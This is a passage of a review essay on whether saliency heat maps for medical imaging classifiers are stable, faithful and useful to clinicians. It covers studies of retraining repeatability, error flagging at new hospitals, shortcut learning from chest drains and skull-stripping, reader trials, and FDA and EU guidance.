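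The repeatability results are the weakest part of the study, because they compare only two trained networks. Under the audit formula for retraining, a single match is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent. The comparison with U-Nets, whose outputs had an SSIM of 0.976, may also exaggerate how poorly saliency maps repeat, because a U-Net's output is mostly blank and blank areas raise SSIM.

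In *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to “Explain” Deep Learning Algorithms*, Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues applied the same four criteria to six methods, using a dataset of 40,561 X-rays of arms and hands. Three methods passed the weight test, four passed repeatability and three passed reproducibility, but none met all four criteria. The abstract describes localisation as reasonable for every method, which appears to conflict with the result for Integrated Gradients. That method passed the other three tests, so it can only have failed localisation.

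Results for individual methods also differed between the two studies. Grad-CAM passed the weight test on both chest datasets and failed it on arm images, while Integrated Gradients did the reverse. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on a pass obtained on a different kind of image from its own.

### Should the map change when the prediction does?

If a test measures only stability, a map that never changes gets the best score. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, avoid this problem with a measure called prediction–saliency correlation. It tests whether the map changes when an alteration to the image changes the prediction (sensitivity) and stays the same when the prediction does (robustness).

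One study tested seven attribution methods on 191,229 chest X-rays and 7,022 MRI scans. On the X-rays, the correlation between changes in the map and changes in the prediction was at most 0.25 for sensitivity and 0.12 for robustness, so how much a map changed was a poor guide to whether the prediction had changed.

They also tested a commercial vendor's research prototype without access to its internal workings. Subtle alterations to the images lowered its area under the ROC curve by 8.6 per cent but left the saliency maps unaffected, so the stable maps gave no sign that the prototype had got worse. Looking at the X-rays would not have helped much either, since two radiologists who examined 270 pairs of images identified the altered ones less than 44.8 per cent of the time.

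A high correlation would still not prove that a map is faithful. Suppose software drew the same blob in the centre of every X-ray and made it brighter as the predicted probability rose. The map would change exactly when the prediction did, and any measure that responds to brightness would score it highly, even though the blob's position would not show which part of the X-ray the classifier had used.

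### Is a finding more likely to be right if the map looks right?

In 2022, Saporta and colleagues published the first benchmark that compared saliency maps of chest X-rays with radiologists' markings. All seven methods located findings significantly less well than the radiologists did, as Elangovan and Ting recount. In November 2026, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria still found a gap when they compared maps with radiologists on 520 findings in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* The radiologists' chosen point fell inside the reference outline 88.8 per cent of the time, while the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map did so 57.5 per cent of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1 per cent for a vision transformer.

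Their main question was whether a map can warn a clinician that a finding is wrong. They trained both networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions. To score how plausible a map was, they used what they call anatomical enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the saliency that lies in the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

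If the chest covers 60 per cent of the image and contains 90 per cent of the saliency, $E$ is 1.5. A uniform map has an $E$ of 1.

They then took the findings that a network had flagged as present and asked how often a correct flag scores higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. They compared $E$ with the network's confidence, measured as the distance between its output and the threshold for a flag. They also built an error detector from confidence and from the agreement between predictions for the X-ray and its mirror image, and tested whether adding $E$ improved it. These are the results for DenseNet-121:

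| Hospital | Enrichment alone | Confidence alone | Effect of adding enrichment to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

Enrichment was no better than chance at two of the three sites. In Hanoi it was somewhat informative, but adding it made the detector worse. At NIH, flags with more concentrated maps had been slightly more likely to be wrong after accounting for confidence, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, the relation was reversed. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to a different mix of findings, and note that the NIH labels, which came from written reports, contain errors.

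Wrong flags had plausible maps for a simple reason. A confident false alarm comes from something in the image that looks like the disease, and that something is usually in the chest. For DenseNet-121, the map isn't even a separate piece of evidence. The network averages its last grid of features and applies a linear layer, so before Grad-CAM discards negative values, its map $M_c$ satisfies

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = Z \, (z_c - b_c)$$

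where $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid, $z_c$ is the class score and $b_c$ is a constant. The map spreads the class score over the image. A radiologist who treats the prediction and the map as two witnesses is counting one witness twice.

When Chapagai and colleagues randomised the final layer of both networks, the Grad-CAM maps changed almost completely. The maps therefore passed the weight test, but they still failed to identify errors. The study did not measure the maps' stability, so a map that changes under slight noise could still be a better warning of an error than a map in the wrong place. Testing this would only require calculating a stability score for each decision and comparing it with confidence in the same way.

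### When every retraining gives the same wrong map

A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. Arun and colleagues mention that a classifier might use the drain, because its presence in an image implies that someone has already made the diagnosis. Suppose a test set has 100 patients with a pneumothorax, 80 of whom have a drain, and 900 without a pneumothorax, 18 of whom have a drain for another reason. A network that only detects drains finds 80 per cent of the cases, gives a false alarm for 2 per cent of the other patients and has an accuracy of 96 per cent.

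Drains are easy to see, so the network may well learn this shortcut every time the hospital retrains it. A retraining audit would then find no change, however many networks the hospital trained. The map would also be faithful, and it might look plausible because part of the drain lies inside the chest. In an emergency department, where new patients have no drain yet, the network would miss every pneumothorax.

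Training on different patients from the same hospital wouldn't help, because they too would mostly have drains. The hospital would find the fault by measuring accuracy separately for patients with and without a drain. This test requires no saliency map, though a map could give someone the idea of running it.

Preparing the images can also create a shortcut that is then present in every scan. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) studied software that removes the skull from brain scans, a common step before training. The researchers used 1,980 scans, half from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and half from 201 healthy people. They trained the same network on scans with and without the skull, both in the original shades of grey and reduced to black and white at three thresholds. They computed maps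 with layer-wise relevance propagation and compared them with the maps for grey scans without the skull.

| Scans | Accuracy | Pearson | SSIM | Overlap of the areas with the top 10% of relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull removed, grey | 81.6% | reference | reference | reference |
| Skull removed, black and white | 78.1–81.6% | 0.51–0.58 | 0.80–0.91 | 0.15–0.17 |
| Whole head, grey | 71.1% | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
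| Whole head, black and white | 62.5–78.0% | 0.08–0.23 | 0.72–0.87 | 0.00–0.01 |

In scans with the skull removed, eliminating the shades of grey hardly reduced accuracy, so the networks could classify the scans without the texture of the brain tissue. The heat maps concentrated on the outline of the brain, which becomes a sharp edge when the skull is removed. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on this edge as a shortcut.

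The evidence for a shortcut is good but incomplete. The brain shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, and a black-and-white scan still shows its shape, so the networks could have used real shrinkage as well as the artificial edge. With one version of the whole-head scans, the networks reached 78 per cent accuracy without skull removal. The table again shows how much the choice of score matters. For one set of black-and-white whole-head scans, SSIM with the reference maps was 0.87, but Pearson correlation was 0.08 and the brightest areas did not overlap.

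Tinauer and colleagues trained a network 30 times on each version of the scans, combining ten samples of the data with three sets of initial weights. But they compared maps only between versions, using the best run on the grey scans without the skull and, for each other version, the run with the same data sample and initial weights. Their figures therefore don't show how much the maps varied between retrainings. If the networks use the edge, there is little reason to expect retraining to change that, since every scan passes through the same software.

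*Explainable Two-Stage Xception-Swin Transformer Learning for Body-Part-Aware Fracture Detection in Musculoskeletal X-Rays* nevertheless takes agreement between Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and occlusion maps on plausible regions, across seven body parts, as confirmation that the network learned real signs of fracture and not shortcuts. Including occlusion is sensible because it tests whether hiding a region changes the output. But surgeons put metal plates where the fracture is, so if a network relied on the plate, all three maps would still mark the right part of the bone, and hiding that part would still lower the network's confidence.

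*An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection*, which uses similar images, more cautiously says that a plausible map doesn't establish that the network identifies disease, because the map may be highlighting normal anatomy, image artefacts or anything else correlated with the label.

### Do heat maps help clinicians catch a wrong model?

A heat map could still make care safer if it helped clinicians notice when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a reader study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The study did not include heat maps, but it shows the effect they would have to counteract.

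Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images, mostly heat maps or similar. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it, and diagnostic decisions improved in 23 of 34. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the AI got wrong. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In both studies that found a benefit, the explanations showed similar cases or evidence for and against the diagnosis, to make clinicians think again.

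The quality of the evidence is low overall. About two thirds of the studies had ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. Among the more careful studies they describe, heat maps did little:

- Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours. Accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with AI predictions, and to 88.5 per cent when SmoothGrad maps were added, a further gain that was not statistically significant. Of the decisions that surgeons changed after seeing an explanation, 31 per cent of the changes were wrong.
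- Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions. Accuracy was lower with more detail than with the simplest display.
- Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) showed Grad-CAM maps to emergency physicians during real work with COVID-19 patients. The physicians did not change their diagnoses.
- Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists reading mammograms. Heat maps did not reduce their reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had drawn these maps by hand, so the result concerns how people respond to heat maps and not any particular attribution method.

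A larger study, cited in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), had a similar result. When 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure saw a biased AI's predictions together with explanations, their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

Some results are more favourable. According to Ud Din and colleagues, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that real-time explanations improved the diagnosis of narrowed neck arteries at three centres. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites Prinster and colleagues (2024), who found that radiologists were more accurate when explanations pointed to image features than when they showed typical examples. It also cites Gaube and colleagues (2023), who found that explanations helped less experienced clinicians but gave experts no significant benefit.

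The largest claimed benefit comes from a study with a weak design. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images without Grad-CAM heat maps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent, and they read about 25 per cent faster. But they had already seen every image before the second reading, which could explain both improvements. Showing half the images with heat maps first would have separated the effect of the maps from the effect of practice.

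None of these studies compared stable maps with unstable ones, so they can't show whether stability would make a heat map more useful. Stability could even do harm, because a map that looks the same every time might make wrong predictions more convincing.

A direct test would show one group of clinicians stable maps and another unstable maps for the same predictions, some of them wrong, and count how often each group rejects the wrong ones. Detecting a rise in that rejection rate from 40 to 50 per cent with the usual 80 per cent power takes about 384 decisions about wrong predictions in each group. If each reader sees 12 wrong predictions, as in the mammogram study, each group needs 32 readers. In practice each group would need somewhat more, because decisions by the same reader aren't independent.

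### Three views of what heat maps are for

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, treat stability as a minimum requirement. All of them work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though the article is research and not agency policy. They propose four criteria for explanations in medical devices, in a fixed order:

1. Consistency: similar images get similar explanations.
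2. Plausibility: the explanation matches what experts would mark.
3. Fidelity: the explanation reflects how the model works.
4. Usefulness: the explanation helps clinicians do the task better or faster.

Applying the criteria in this order saves money because developers can check the first three on existing data, and only the explanations that pass go on to tests with clinicians. Lago and colleagues argue that nobody can depend on a heat map that can change a lot when the patient shifts slightly. In their tests on synthetic mammograms, heat maps changed noticeably with the radiation dose and the angle of the image, although the model's accuracy remained stable.

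This is a reasonable requirement for a fixed device, but it covers changes to the image and not to the training, so passing it proves less than the word "consistency" might suggest. The article also sets no pass mark and leaves developers to justify one for each application.

The order of the second and third criteria is harder to defend. Lago and colleagues describe a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using information in the background of the image. A map that shows this accurately has high fidelity but low plausibility. They say that developers should evaluate the two independently, but they also require an explanation to pass both before clinicians see it. A developer who follows that procedure would reject the map that exposed the fault, when the right response would be to reject the classifier.

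Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, hold that explanations like heat maps can't justify a decision about an individual patient. A heat map shows where in the image the network responded, but not what it responded to. If the map highlights the lower right lung, a radiologist will tend to assume that the network responded to the cloudy patch there, but it could have responded to the edge of the heart or the texture of the image. A stable map doesn't show which of these it was either. Ghassemi and colleagues would rely instead on thorough validation of the device.

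The results of Chapagai and colleagues support this view. DenseNet-121 detected 42.4 per cent of the cases of fluid in the lungs (edema) at NIH but only 0.8 per cent at Stanford, although it still ranked patients fairly well. The threshold for flagging a case no longer suited the patients. Testing the model on labelled X-rays from the new hospital shows this immediately, and adjusting the threshold can correct it. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* also asks for measurable benefit in real clinical work, and points to large trials such as MASAI, which tested AI in breast cancer screening.

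Validation is also limited, because it covers only the patients and conditions in the test. The network that detects drains would pass in any hospital where most patients with a pneumothorax already have a drain, unless someone suspected the problem and tested for it.

Heat maps can help developers find faults in a classifier even if the maps are sometimes wrong. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* describes how DeGrave and colleagues found that networks for detecting COVID-19 relied on markers, annotations and image borders instead of signs of the disease in the lungs. They suggested that explanations should be a prerequisite for using AI in clinical practice. If a map marks a border or a drain, a developer can hide or remove that object and see whether the prediction changes, and a false lead wastes only an afternoon.

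Stability also helps locate the cause. If the border shows up in the map from only one network out of 30, another training run may avoid it. If it shows up in all 30 maps, the developer should look at the data, the preparation of the images and the attribution method. But even if all 30 maps mark the lung, the networks may still rely on a shortcut inside the lung area.

These positions are partly compatible. Lago and colleagues also want tests with clinicians, and a developer can use heat maps to decide what to validate. The disagreement is mainly over whether to show the map to the clinician at the point of care. The reader studies so far give little reason to show it as a safeguard against wrong predictions, however stable it is.

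### What do regulators ask for?

Official guidance calls for explainability, but only in general terms. Chapagai and colleagues note that international consensus guidance lists explainability among six principles for trustworthy AI in health care. Elangovan and Ting cite a 2024 study by McNamara, Yi and Lotter, which found that explainability varies considerably among the devices the FDA has cleared. This variation suggests that the agency does not enforce a common standard.

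Elangovan and Ting say that FDA guidance from 2025 requires explainability in proportion to clinical risk but gives no way to resolve disagreements between attribution methods. The document they cite is narrower and recommends what manufacturers should submit when they want advance approval for planned changes to an AI device. FDA guidance of this kind also doesn't bind manufacturers.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to be accurate and robust, and to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The Act doesn't prescribe an attribution method or limit how much an explanation may vary between training runs.

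So a manufacturer could satisfy these general demands without any evidence that its saliency maps are stable. Elangovan and Ting ask that submissions name the attribution method, which shows how early the discussion is.

Such evidence would be most useful when a manufacturer plans to change an approved device. If it retrains the device on new patients, for example, it can compare the old and new maps for the same X-rays. If many maps change while accuracy stays the same, the new network may be using different information, and the manufacturer should repeat the tests on separate groups of patients, such as those with and without a drain. Those tests are still necessary if the maps stay the same, because the old network may have been relying on the drain.
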